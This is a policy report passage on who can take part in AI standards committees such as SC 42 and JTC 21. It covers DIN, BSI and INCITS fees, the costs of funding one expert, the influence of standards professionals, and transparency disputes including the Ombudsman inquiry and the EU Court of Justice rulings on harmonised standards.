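The Commission has acted on worries about corporate power. In 2022 it criticised the European standards bodies for giving some corporate interests too much voting power, and it singled out ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, where companies are members in their own right. It then left ETSI out of its request for AI standards. Gornet notes that observers saw this as an attempt to limit foreign influence. In JTC 21 a company has to work through a national body, which limits its influence if the mirror committee includes people who disagree with it. In a committee with two civil society members out of 89, that disagreement has to come mostly from other companies.

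Excluding companies would therefore do more harm than good, but a few narrower limits would answer most of the objections without losing the companies' knowledge. A chair who knew participants' employers could count colleagues from the same company as one voice when judging consensus. National bodies could avoid choosing a head of delegation whose employer has a large stake in the draft. A working group could ask an outside researcher to look for what a company's procedure fails to test before accepting it as a first draft.

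## What it takes to get a seat and keep it

Anyone who wants to help write an SC 42 standard normally has to join through a national standards body. Suppose a researcher at a small non-profit institute in Berlin has studied how models can hide dangerous capabilities during a test, and wants to work on SC 42's testing standards. She has to apply to DIN, the German national body, rather than to ISO or IEC, and take an active part in DIN's mirror committee before DIN will send her to SC 42.

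### From guest to expert

DIN has one AI committee for both SC 42 and JTC 21. Since 2024, four groups under it have handled most individual projects, one each for basic standards and conformity, data, trustworthiness, and applications. The trustworthiness group would suit the researcher because it also follows SC 42's work on testing. If she were more interested in functional safety, she would have to join a separate group at DKE, Germany's electrotechnical standards organisation.

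DIN's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of its information technology committee, describes how people join. A researcher contacts the DIN employee who looks after the group, and may be able to attend one or two meetings as a guest. To become a member, she needs her institute's authorisation, must accept DIN's rules and must contribute to its costs. The work is open to everyone in principle, but each committee chooses its own members and normally has no more than 21. It must also keep a balance of interests, so she could argue for a seat on the grounds that nobody in the group yet works on severe harm.

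DIN expects the delegates it sends abroad to represent the position its committee has agreed on, but ISO's rules let experts in a working group speak for themselves. If the German committee had rejected the researcher's proposal, she would have to decide how hard to press it in SC 42, knowing that the committee could later choose someone else.

In Britain, an organisation nominates a candidate, who may be an employee, a volunteer or a contractor hired for the purpose. The candidate fills in an application form, and a BSI employee interviews those who pass the first stage. According to BSI, a nomination does not entitle anyone to join a committee or stay on it, because BSI makes the final decision. Members must attend training sessions and report back to any organisation that nominated them.

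Candidates also have to know that a committee is looking for members. In October 2022, the technology trade association techUK listed BSI's AI committee among those that would benefit from more techUK members and asked volunteers to get in touch (techUK, 2022). A researcher outside the association would have had to find the committee without this invitation.

The American mirror committee for SC 42 belongs to INCITS, which develops information technology standards. INCITS's *Membership Info* describes its committees as open to all organisations that their work affects. To join, an organisation has an authorised representative sign an agreement and pays an annual fee. This appears to involve less personal selection than BSI's process. Organisations with an AI safety interest can join. A partial list of participants that INCITS published by April 2024 consisted mostly of companies and government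 agencies, but it also included two universities and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports research on catastrophic risks.

### What the national bodies charge

DIN's fee table for 2026 sets a basic contribution of €1,350 plus 7% VAT for up to two seats held by one expert, although the annual report gives this as the price of each seat. Under the fee table, the researcher could sit on the main AI committee and in the trustworthiness group for €1,350. Joining all four groups and the main committee would cost her €2,700.

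Professors, non-commercial consumers, and people from public authorities and public research institutes pay nothing. The public-sector exemption is based on an agreement between DIN and the German government. Charities and other non-governmental organisations are not on the list of exemptions, so the researcher's institute would have to pay for her, while a colleague doing the same work at a public university would be exempt.

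Her institute could save money by joining DIN. DIN's 2025 price list set membership at €400 for an organisation with two to ten staff. Members with fewer than 2,000 employees pay nothing for one expert's first two seats, so joining would cost less than half the basic contribution it replaced.

In 2024, INCITS charged $2,275 for membership of a technical committee, including access to the international work that the committee mirrors. The fee covers one principal representative and any number of alternates from an organisation. An institute can therefore share the work among several people, but a company with a large standards team benefits far more. A British applicant should ask BSI about any charges before budgeting.

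American public bodies pay too. In June 2026, NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, announced in *Sole Source Membership Procurement* (2026) that it would buy INCITS membership, including the AI committee, for the year starting in December. The seller was the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of leading American technology providers. NIST also planned to buy a place on INCITS's Executive Board, a much more expensive kind of membership. In 2024, a place on the board cost $46,000 for large technology producers and $11,100 for those with revenue below $25 million.

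Fees can also depend on the type of organisation. INCITS's *DPP Membership Fees* covers a newer committee on digital product passports, which are electronic records of a product's origin and materials. Companies with revenue above $10 million pay $8,500, while non-governmental organisations, consumer groups and universities pay $2,500. Any organisation can ask in writing for a full or partial waiver. If INCITS introduced the same scale for AI, large companies would pay much more than in 2024, and an institute would pay slightly more unless it got a waiver.

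### Who can't get in this way

An expert without an organisation behind her has trouble getting a seat. DIN requires authorisation from the body that sends her, and INCITS requires a signature on behalf of an organisation. A doctoral student might get that signature from her university, but a researcher between jobs may have nobody to ask. If she lived in Britain, she could ask a charity to nominate her to BSI as a volunteer.

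Nationality matters more than any fee for people in countries that take little part in SC 42. Most of the world's countries are neither P-members nor O-members. A specialist in one of them would have to persuade her national body to join, and it would then need people to read and vote on drafts. A national body with a small staff could sensibly decide to spend that effort on food safety or building standards instead.

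A few international organisations can appoint experts to SC 42 as liaison members, which gives some people another way in. People can also do technical work for one of these organisations without joining SC 42. For example, the benchmarking consortium MLCommons invites people to contribute to its AI Risk and Reliability working group, which feeds into its work on standards. Two recent ISO/IEC standards on testing AI cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples, and the consortium is contributing to another on what makes a good benchmark. Contributors don't have to go through the ISO process, but they can't argue for their ideas in SC 42 because MLCommons decides what to put forward there.

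### What one expert costs in a year

The budget below is for the researcher in Berlin, who sits on DIN's main AI committee and its trustworthiness group, and works on one or two drafts in SC 42. According to DIN's report, the main committee met eight times in 2025 and the group nine times. The fee is DIN's 2026 rate. All the other figures are assumptions, including a cost of €50 an hour for her time, based on €85,000 a year for salary and employer's contributions and 1,700 working hours.

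| Item | Calculation | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| German meetings | 17 meetings, each with 3 hours of discussion and 3 of preparation: 102 hours | €5,100 | Meetings from DIN; hours assumed |
| SC 42 working group calls | 40 calls of 2 hours: 80 hours | €4,000 | Assumed |
| Reading drafts and writing comments | 5 hours a week for 44 weeks: 220 hours | €11,000 | Assumed |
| Week-long SC 42 meetings | 2 weeks of 40 hours: 80 hours | €4,000 | Assumed |
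| Talking to other experts and reporting to the institute | 2 hours a week for 44 weeks: 88 hours | €4,400 | Assumed |
| DIN contribution | €1,350 plus 7% VAT, without a discount | €1,445 | DIN, 2026 |
| Travel | €3,000 for a trip outside Europe, €1,500 within Europe and €300 for local and other meeting costs | €4,800 | Assumed |
| Published standards | 10 at €150 each | €1,500 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **570 hours** | **€36,245** | |

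The work takes about 570 hours a year, a third of a full-time job. Her time makes up 79% of the cost, and DIN's fee only 4%. Abolishing the fee would help a small charity, but it would not enable an unpaid volunteer to work that many hours.

The total depends heavily on the assumed hourly cost. If the institute had to pay €100 an hour to keep a specialist whom AI companies also wanted to hire, the total would rise to €64,745. The institute could save €4,800 by having her attend every meeting online, but she would miss the informal bargaining during breaks.

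At the original rate, supporting the researcher for the 36 months of an SC 42 project would cost about €109,000. Supporting one expert from each of the five countries that a project on loss of control needs would cost roughly €544,000 over the same period, if costs elsewhere were similar. Five employers sharing that expense might not notice it much, but a single funder would probably see it as a large grant for one document that SC 42 might not publish.

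### Paying to read the standards

Members of DIN's committees get working documents through its online server. They may still have to buy the finished standards that a draft refers to, and an expert unfamiliar with those standards could waste a meeting proposing requirements they already contain. Individual prices are often modest, ranging from about €11 to over €116 in DIN Media's *Preisliste 2026* for German electrotechnical standards. The budget uses a higher price for international AI standards, so ten of them would cost slightly more than the DIN contribution.

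The price of the documents is a greater obstacle for people who haven't yet decided to take part. A small charity might have to buy several just to find out whether any concern its work. A university library may have a subscription, and employees of a large company can usually look the documents up at no personal cost.

Some European standards should become easier to access. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The European Commission accepts that it must disclose them, but only after it has cited them in the Official Journal. EN 18286 should therefore be the first AI Act standard that it has to disclose. Most of SC 42's standards are not part of EU law, so the ruling doesn't make them free.

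Free access to standards might make participation in committees more expensive. DIN earns its money mainly by selling standards, publications and services, and in 2025 its information technology committee couldn't close a gap in its own funding. If DIN lost sales income, it could ask governments or committee members to make up the difference. A higher contribution would hurt small institutes more than large companies, so reformers who want free standards should also ask who will pay for the committees.

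### What EU funding covers

The European Commission gives money each year to the four Annex III organisations for their work on standards. On average, it pays:

- €1.65 million to Small Business Standards, which represents small firms;
- €1.37 million to ANEC, which represents consumers;
- €833,000 to ECOS, which represents environmental interests;
- €366,000 to ETUC, which represents workers.

These sums cover standards in every field, not only AI. Total funding for the four grew between 2015 and 2023 as new laws created more work for them. AI safety organisations don't get this support because none is an Annex III organisation.

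In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited its 2025 evaluation of the standardisation regulation, which found that EU funding mostly offsets the four organisations' costs, including running the organisation, coordinating members, spreading information and reporting to the EU. That finding is plausible as a description of their accounts, but an organisation with a fixed grant usually plans only the work it can pay for. If ETUC could afford ten experts and sent ten, the grant would offset the cost even if ETUC needed forty to do the job properly.

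ETUC's whole grant would pay for about ten experts at the cost in the Berlin budget, with nothing left for an office or for coordinating its members. One expert in each of JTC 21's five working groups would use half of it. ETUC may not pay its experts at this rate, and employers or unions may contribute some experts' time. Still, the comparison shows why following AI closely could leave ETUC little money for machinery, chemicals or other subjects that affect workers.

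The Commission reports that the four organisations still have difficulty with the length of projects, the cost of taking part, how standards bodies are run, and a lack of awareness and skills. Some of these complaints came up again at a March hearing at the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body. The EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026) reports that Guido De Jongh of ETUC said at the hearing that fees create barriers for non-commercial organisations. ETUC has an obvious interest in more funding, but the Commission has so far described largely the same obstacles.

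The grants go to European organisations, while countries cast the votes. ANEC can send an expert to JTC 21 from Brussels, but a consumer group that wants to change its own country's vote has to take part at national level. The group must pay the fee and find the hours itself unless ANEC or someone else passes on some money. The Annex III organisations told the Commission's evaluators that patchy national participation weakens their influence in Europe.

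Other support is smaller or shorter-lived. The Commission has paid for specific activities to help civil society and small firms take part. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project, has run calls for individual specialists to apply for grants to work on information technology standards. Such a grant can pay for somebody to write a first draft, but applicants should check that a call is open and plan how to continue after the grant ends. In 2025, Germany's economy ministry helped fund the development of new subjects in DIN's information technology committee. DIN set up two new groups as a result, but the money did not pay for charities' experts to join them.

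The funding could change. At the March hearing, Sophia Zakari of SMEunited, an association for small firms, asked for money in the EU's next long-term budget specifically for organisations such as Small Business Standards. Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, said better participation was one aim of its revision of the standardisation regulation. At the time, the Commission expected to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026.

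### What money can't fix

A funder can pay for the researcher's time, her travel, DIN's contribution, the standards she needs, and training, which would help with the lack of skills. But it can't make DIN's group accept a new member when the group already has 21, or make BSI choose her over another candidate. The limit of 21 is sensible, since a larger group would find it harder to agree on a text. But existing members have a say in who joins, and they may see no need for an expert on a problem that has never come up in their work.

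An applicant can improve her chances without spending much money. She could use her guest meetings to offer a usable sentence for a draft under discussion, which would show the members what she can add. She could also volunteer for a dull task nobody else wants, such as checking a draft's definitions against older standards. This would probably help more than a general speech about severe harm, and it would let her learn the group's habits before she asks it to accept something difficult.

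At the March hearing, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum described financial barriers, meetings and materials that people with disabilities can't use, and unequal treatment at national level. He said an accountable public body with balanced representation should develop the standards that support EU policies, as the US Access Board does for accessibility, instead of the existing standards bodies. National committees would then no longer choose the members. The new body would still need engineers who understood the products, and it would have to decide whether AI safety interests should have a seat.

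Even an expert with enough money may not be able to stay for a whole project, because three years is longer than many research contracts. The researcher in Berlin might leave her institute just as the comments on her clause arrived, and her successor would need authorisation, a place in the group and time to learn the reasons for the clause's wording. A company can often promote somebody who has attended the meetings for years. An institute should therefore involve a second person from the first year, if only for an hour or two a week. In the United States this adds no fees, because the second person can join as an alternate. DIN would treat the second person as another expert, and the institute would have to pay €1,350 if it had already used its one free place.

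## People who make standards for a living

Standards professionals are people whose main paid work is taking part in standards committees or managing that work. Some have followed these committees for decades, whereas three years is a long time for a research institute to keep one person on a draft. Other members, such as engineers, lecturers and company founders, fit the meetings around another job. The standards professionals often know the rules better than anyone else in the room, and a newcomer who wants to change a text will probably need their help.

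### Where standards professionals work

Large technology companies employ their own standards staff. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 12 and 14 June* includes biographies of several of them. The biographies were written while ISO/IEC 42001 was still a draft, so some of their jobs may have changed. Marta Janczarski was Microsoft's national standards officer in Ireland and edited ISO/IEC 42001. Peter Deussen held the same post in Germany and was one of the chairs of DIN's AI committee. He took part in SC 42 and JTC 21, and edited international standards on AI risk management and impact assessment. Norbert Bensalem of IBM France had worked on standards for 13 years and chaired the French mirror committee for JTC 1.

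Consultants sell similar skills to several clients, sometimes after a career in a large company. Paul Cotton led much of Microsoft's standards work until he retired in 2017, and he was running his own firm when he convened SC 42's foundational group. Aurelie Jacquet advised large Australian companies on the responsible use of AI and chaired the committee that represents Australia in SC 42.

The staff of national bodies rarely decide what a standard requires, but they influence who gets to decide. In openparliament.ca's *Who selects the committee members?*, a Canadian standards official says her colleagues look for members in industry and universities and check that each represents a legitimate interest, not a personal one. A consumer representative, for example, must represent a group of consumers or consumers' general interest. An official who applied the same test to an AI safety researcher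 would have to decide whom the researcher represented. Senior officials can also influence which subjects get a committee at all. Olle Sturén, who became head of ISO in 1968, set up committees in areas he thought critical, such as shipping containers, according to MIT Sloan.

Public-interest groups have a few specialists of their own. Natalia Giorgi, who has long represented trade unions for ETUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that combining everyone's feedback while taking part in meetings was "a full-time job".

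### What they do during a project

Standards professionals start work before a project is approved. They read each new proposal and check whether its scope would let the drafters address their employer's concern. If it wouldn't, they ask a national body to suggest a change during the ballot, because changing a few words then can prevent years of argument later.

Once drafting begins, a standards professional has to turn a concern into text that a committee can use. For example, an auditor can't check "Developers should make sure that tests are not misleading", so the professional might write "The developer shall record how many of the test requests the model refused" instead. This requirement can't go in a note, because ISO's drafting rules don't allow requirements there.

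Much of the negotiation happens between meetings, such as when a multinational argues for the same wording in several national committees. A member of 802.11, the working group at the engineers' association IEEE that writes the Wi-Fi standards, recalled that the companies NCR, Aironet and Harris agreed on the main issues outside the group and then brought them in for debate. The recollection appears in *Shaping Standards*, by Kai Jakobs, a computer scientist who studies standards work.

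During the meetings, the professional looks for wording that two opponents can both accept, and volunteers for the subgroup that will write it. Afterwards she compares the new draft with what the group agreed. If she does this reliably for a year or two, her colleagues may ask her to become an editor. Editors do a lot of extra work, and *Success in ICT Standards Setting* (Jakobs, 2013) warns against underestimating the influence of people who are willing to do it.

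### How attendance becomes influence

A few people do most of the talking in a typical committee, if one group studied in *Who influences standardisation processes?* (Ingvarson, 2025) is a fair guide. Johan Ingvarson, a risk researcher at Lund University, spent about 300 hours in ISO, CEN and Swedish committees between 2020 and 2023, as a working member whose colleagues knew he was also studying them. In one ISO group, which was considering whether to revise a risk management standard, he counted the contributions of 49 members over 38 online meetings.

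Five people made 46% of the contributions and ten made 72%. The other 39 made about 13 each over nearly three years. Another 17 people signed up but never attended. Members who spoke fluent English, in Ingvarson's judgement, averaged 2.4 contributions per meeting, and the others averaged 1.0. The count leaves out the convenor and the secretary, and speaking often doesn't necessarily change the text. But members who rarely speak have to rely on others to raise their points.

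Knowing the procedure and the older standards gives experienced members another advantage. Ingvarson saw members close a discussion by claiming that another committee had already covered the topic, even when this wasn't entirely true. A newcomer who hasn't read the other committee's standard can't dispute the claim. She may not even follow the conversation, because members use a lot of jargon. One member used the word "dogs" for standards nobody wants or needs, without explaining it.

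Personal trust takes longer to gain. Jakobs thinks a company's most promising approach is to keep sending the same capable people, because they build networks that let them settle problems informally, often before a meeting. Colleagues may find expertise alone hard to recognise. Ingvarson suggests that many groups don't last long enough for members to learn who knows the subject, so confidence and personality can sway them more.

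This is why a leading researcher who attends two meetings may change very little. The group may like her proposal for a test of dangerous capabilities and agree to come back to it. Four months later, an engineer from a model developer says the test would take too long, and nobody present knows whether he is right, so the group drops it. Ingvarson saw members welcome technically sound proposals and later reject them because nobody was there to campaign for them. The researcher's best use of her two visits is probably to find a regular member who understands the proposal and will defend it after she leaves.

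### Whom committee members speak for

ISO expects experts in working groups to act in a personal capacity, but someone usually pays them. Baron and Kanevskaia's *Competition for SDO leadership positions* describes the "dual allegiance" of many board members and working group chairs, who should act for all of an organisation's stakeholders but work for one of them.

Jakobs began asking committee members about their work in the 1990s. His doctoral thesis, *User Participation in Standardisation Processes*, combined interviews with a survey about e-mail standards, conducted largely by e-mail. *The Making of Standards* (Jakobs, Procter and Williams, 2001) reported the views of senior committee members at ISO, the telecommunications body ITU and the internet body IETF. About a third of the ISO respondents said that individuals had the most power. Many respondents from ISO and ITU thought that speaking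 for or against a proposal at a meeting influenced technical decisions more than anything else. Jakobs later called the study "smallish", so the proportions are only a rough guide.

Jakobs, Procter and Williams (2001), in *Standardisation and Implementation of Information Technology*, found that committee members from companies that buy technology tended to see themselves as representing their own company rather than users in general, and to ask for what it needed. A hospital's expert on an AI committee might likewise describe the hospital's needs well without speaking for its patients.

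The 802.11 group is a better test of loyalty, because its members vote as individuals. Jakobs and others sent 16 open-ended questions to people who had played an important part in it. Jakobs doesn't give the number of replies and calls the findings a snapshot. Most respondents said that members normally supported their employer's or client's proposal, although some had worked for the best technical solution regardless. One respondent remembered a person who successfully argued against his own company and afterwards lost or left his job. Another described a deadlock between two companies. After the larger one bought the smaller, the same people sat on the committee, but those from the smaller company voted with their new employer.

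Members who voted against their employer's position were sometimes acting tactically. Some wanted to look fair-minded. Others expected their side to lose and switched because only someone who had voted with the winners could later ask the group to reconsider. But members also resisted domination by any one company. Several respondents said the group might change a solution that a company had already built so that its competitors would not start at a disadvantage.

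These accounts are people's memories of their colleagues in a field where companies had a lot of money at stake, and AI committees may work differently. In SC 42, national bodies cast the votes, so an expert has fewer chances to defy her employer in a ballot. But experts in working groups, who do most of the drafting, should face similar pressure to support their employers' text. Although the rules ask experts to be independent, a chair would be unwise to assume that they are.

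### Craft and conflicts of interest

Committees need people who can write. Ingvarson saw a group give the main work on a guideline to volunteers who lacked the writing skills for it. Professionals should write better, and they may also be more neutral about competing methods. Jakobs advises companies to be careful about sending research staff, who may push their own inventions instead of supporting the company's strategy. A professional who didn't invent any of the proposed tests can give one up more easily, but she may be much less neutral about a requirement that would cost her employer money.

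Consultants in JTC 21 don't have to declare publicly who pays them to represent an interest, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and at meetings the other participants hear only their name and country. A consultant could therefore argue for an easier test on behalf of a model developer while everyone else took it as an independent opinion. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suspected such arrangements, but the group didn't identify a consultant who had done this.

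Consultants who prepare companies for certification have a different interest, because they get more work when more companies need a certificate. This doesn't necessarily make them favour weak standards, but the requirements they support may not be the ones that would do most to prevent severe harm. For example, a long list of required documents may create more work for them than a short, difficult test of the model.

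Expertise and a financial interest often come from the same job. When the workshop biographies were written, Arnault Ioualalen edited SC 42's series on the robustness of neural networks and ran Numalis, which makes software for checking robustness. Susanne Kuch led the project on rules for bodies that certify AI management systems while working for Germany's accreditation body, which assesses certifiers. Jacquet chaired the Australian committee while advising an institute that was developing an AI certification programme. These jobs help explain their expertise but are not evidence that any of the three favoured an employer or client.

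Committees can manage such conflicts without excluding people. The consultancy Ernst & Young, which has industry clients and takes part in JTC 21, assessed earlier draft harmonised standards for the European Commission. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the firm would not assess the AI standards. Within a committee, consultants could tell the chair which of their clients have a stake in a draft, although some clients would object to losing their anonymity.

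### Hiring a professional or training a researcher

A standards professional representing AI safety interests would need to understand capability tests well enough to notice when a compromise makes one useless. For example, a working group might agree that developers must test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, but only "where practicable". If each developer can decide what is practicable, few may run the test. The professional would also need to know the procedure, the related standards and which delegates can persuade their national mirror committees.

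She would need clear instructions too. Jakobs advises companies to tell their delegates whether they want a particular solution or just want a standard to exist. An institute has to make the same choice. If it hasn't decided whether a weak testing standard is better than none, its delegate will have to decide for it during a meeting.

An institute that hires an experienced standards professional gets procedural knowledge and contacts immediately. This can save a lot of time. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that just getting access to documents had taken nine months. The 802.11 survey suggests that some people adopt a new employer's position, which would help the institute when the professional joins but could hurt it if she later leaves for a model developer. The greater risk is that she won't know enough about AI safety to object to a qualifier like "where practicable".

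A researcher would notice the problem but would have to learn the procedure. Courses can help, although those run by ANSI and ASTM, another American standards body, mainly teach people to follow the organisations' rules, according to *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*. There is also a professional credential, Certified Standards Professional, which TU Graz lists Jakobs as holding. The researcher would have to learn negotiation mostly by attending meetings, and might find it hard to accept a colleague's test in place of her own.

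The history of Wi-Fi gives some reason to think training can work. Very few of Jakobs's respondents had any previous experience with standards, yet they became important members of the group. But they typically attended almost every meeting, and most people at those meetings came from manufacturers that could afford to keep sending them. An institute would also have to keep sending its researcher.

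People with both technical and diplomatic skills are hard to find, as Jakobs points out, so an institute may do best to combine the two approaches, for example by training a researcher and paying an experienced consultant for a few days a month to check her drafts and introduce her to delegates. It should ask about a consultant's other clients before hiring one. If it can afford only one person, a researcher is probably more useful while the group is still choosing a test method, and a professional once countries are deciding how to vote.

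## What outsiders can see of the work

Outsiders can see what SC 42 and JTC 21 plan to write and what they finally publish, but very little of the negotiation in between. Neither committee publishes who pays the people in its working groups, so while an institute can ask a consultant about her other clients before hiring her, it will find it much harder to learn who pays the group's other members.

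| Material | SC 42 | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| List of projects | Public | Public |
| Working drafts | Participants only | Participants only |
| Enquiry drafts | Through national bodies | Through national bodies |
| Minutes and working papers | Participants only | Participants only |
| Names of officers | Public | Partly public |
| Names of other experts | No public list | Participants only |
| Experts' employers | No public list | Not on the committee's own list |
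| Finished standards | For sale | For sale; the Commission must disclose those it has cited |

EU law sets a minimum level of disclosure for JTC 21's work. Under the 2012 regulation on standardisation, CEN and CENELEC must publish a work programme and send the Commission any draft it asks for. They must also report to the Commission every year, and an annex to CEN's report includes information on its work programmes (CEN, 2026). The regulation gives the public no similar right to ask for a draft.

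Under CEN-CENELEC's internal rules, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work. The documents are on an online platform that CEN and ISO own, and each reader needs a personal login. Even at the European Commission, only a limited number of officials have access, under an agreement with CEN-CENELEC. The public enquiry is open to everyone, but people get the draft and submit comments through a national body.

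CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, citing a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. That newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), warns that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national body for details. It gives the number of comments on the risk management draft, but a researcher would probably need a contact on the committee to find out whether any of them asked for a test of dangerous capabilities, and why the group refused it.

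Copyright limits what participants can publish. They assign CEN-CENELEC the right to exploit their contributions, but they can keep using their own material as long as this doesn't harm the exploitation of the joint text. An institute could therefore probably publish a test it had proposed, but not the draft the test was meant for or the other experts' replies.

### The rule against naming participants

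CEN-CENELEC's officers present a code of conduct at the start of each meeting. Under the code, experts who use information from the work that isn't in the official minutes should reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" unless those participants have agreed. This is close to the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it.

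An expert can still say that she belongs to JTC 21 and name her employer. The wording also doesn't prevent CEN and CENELEC from publishing a membership list. But a consumer representative who heard a company's employee argue against a requirement can't tell a journalist which company it was. The code's rule doesn't apply to exchanges recorded in the minutes, but the minutes are confidential too.

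The code presents the rule as a matter of respect for other people and for the "professional culture" of European standardisation. The Commission has given different reasons for withholding minutes, citing personal data protection and copyright in a January 2025 reply quoted in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. A better argument for the code's rule is that experts can change their minds or disagree with their employers more easily if nobody outside will read about it.

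### James Elliott Construction

The EU's Court of Justice gave the first of two rulings on the legal status of harmonised standards in October 2016, in case C-613/14. James Elliott Construction had sued a supplier for breach of contract after crushed stone it bought swelled beneath the floors of a building in Dublin and damaged it. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice several questions about the harmonised standard for this kind of stone.

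The Court first held that it could interpret the standard, even though a private body had written it. The Commission had requested the standard under an EU directive and published its reference in the Official Journal, and products that followed it were presumed to conform to the directive. Because of these legal effects, the standard formed part of EU law.

The Court also relied on the Commission's control over the process. According to the Ombudsman's letter, the judgment requires the Commission to subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and confirm that the final drafts comply before publishing their references. The Court left the contract dispute to the Irish courts, which didn't have to judge the stone by the harmonised standard alone.

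Nobody in the case had asked to see a draft or a list of members, so the Court didn't decide whether outsiders have a right to either. The Commission's monitoring doesn't settle the question, because an official can check a draft without showing it to outsiders.

The Commission says it improved its supervision after the judgment. It revised its template for standardisation requests, wrote guidance for officials who check finished standards, and began publishing references in the legislation section of the Official Journal. It also lists its standardisation handbook as an improvement, but the version it cites dates from 2015, before the judgment.

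### Public.Resource.Org

The second case began in 2018, when two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused because the EU's rules on access to documents, in Regulation 1049/2001, protect commercial interests, including intellectual property. The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal in 2021.

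The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, and annulled the refusal. It reasoned in three steps:

1. Harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, as the Court had held in James Elliott Construction.
2. The rule of law requires free access to EU law, so that people can find out their rights and obligations.
3. The access rules allow disclosure that harms commercial interests if there is an overriding public interest, and free access to the law is such an interest.

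The Court did not rule on whether copyright protected the four standards, because the public interest was enough to decide the case.

The four standards in the Court's judgment were finished and already had legal effects. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points out that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argues that the judgment gives nobody a right to see a draft or the papers behind it, because a draft has no legal effects before citation.

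This is a reasonable reading of the judgment, but the Commission goes further. It says it must refuse requests for preparatory documents because disclosing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. Before refusing, it would still have to consider whether another public interest outweighed that harm. For AI standards, the obvious one is their effect on safety and fundamental rights. The Commission answered that there are other safeguards, since anyone can comment at the enquiry and the European Parliament and member states can formally object to a cited standard. Neither safeguard would show outsiders whose proposal had weakened a draft.

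In practice, access is also limited because the rules cover only documents that an EU institution holds. The Commission held draft standards when it reviewed them all in February 2025, but it says it held no documents showing the experts' employers. It is less clear whether it holds the minutes. Some officials can open JTC 21's folders, but neither ruling settles whether the Commission "holds" a document that its staff can read on somebody else's platform.

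### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory had already asked the Commission for some of these documents. In May 2025 it requested the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of working group 2, which was drafting the standards on quality and risk management. It complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July, before receiving an answer. On 28 August the Commission replied that it didn't receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no access to documents showing the affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked the Commission to reconsider, but didn't.

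The complaint asked the Commission to:

- publish the affiliations of experts who develop harmonised standards;
- make sure that consultants declare their interests and clients;
- have the committees' minutes and working documents published;
- improve the balance of interests.

Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened inquiry 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. The Commission had told the complainant that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it", which she found hard to reconcile with the case law. She sent 13 questions about supervision, transparency and inclusiveness, and asked to inspect several documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

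The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, four weeks after her deadline. It said the complainant had quoted its position incompletely, leaving out its statement that it could refuse to endorse a finished standard. It now accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail, and reported that seven of its officials were following JTC 21 as observers. But it maintained that the standards bodies' internal procedures were their own business. It added that the committee's platform recorded only one affiliation for each expert, the national body that had appointed them.

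In her letter of 30 April, Anjinho thanked the Commission for its detailed answers on monitoring and inclusiveness but said she was still concerned about transparency. She asked whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open during drafting, and how it would handle requests for documents about that work. She also asked for her staff to meet the Commission's before 16 June.

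On 27 November the European Ombudsman published her request that the Commission make the development of the AI standards more transparent. The request isn't binding, and her office supervises the Commission rather than CEN and CENELEC, so any change depends on what the Commission is willing to demand of them. In February the Commission had pointed out that it had not yet cited any standard written for the AI Act. It had since cited EN 18286, as Arthur Cox reported, so it could no longer make that argument about all the standards. On the Commission's reading of the case law, though, the ruling still did not cover the papers behind EN 18286.

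The Commission's most direct option is probably to ask for a public breakdown of experts by employer in its next standardisation request. The current request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report on how they have enabled stakeholders to take part. The Commission could also seek new powers through its revision of the standardisation regulation. Its October proposal aims to increase transparency, according to Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026).

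### Applying the rules for expert groups

Corporate Europe Observatory wants reforms modelled on the rules for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies. The Commission objects mainly that the rule on conflicts of interest would exclude AI providers from JTC 21.

This objection applies to only part of the rules. The 2016 decision that contains them, C(2016) 3301, requires declarations of interests from people appointed in a personal capacity, but companies and associations can also be members and openly represent their own interests. JTC 21 could make a similar distinction. An engineer at a model developer would represent the company, and anyone who claimed to be independent would have to show it.

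The rules on publishing members, agendas and minutes are separate from those on conflicts of interest, so the Commission could ask CEN and CENELEC to adopt only the publication rules. The Commission also argues that expert groups differ in nature from standards committees. They do, but this doesn't clearly favour less openness in standards work, because a cited standard gives a presumption of conformity, while the Commission can ignore an expert group's advice.

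### Would disclosure drive experts away?

The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman gives no example of an expert leaving or refusing to join a committee because of publicity. Many experts seem comfortable with publicity, since Corporate Europe Observatory got most of its names from LinkedIn. SC 42's workshop biographies also name the employers of several editors and convenors.

The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is much more open. Anyone can read its drafts, its minutes and most of its mailing lists, where participants argue under their own names. Large technology companies still send people, which is good evidence that a standards body can be open and still attract companies. However, engineers who join the IETF know its customs in advance, and some members of JTC 21 might object if the rules changed halfway through a project.

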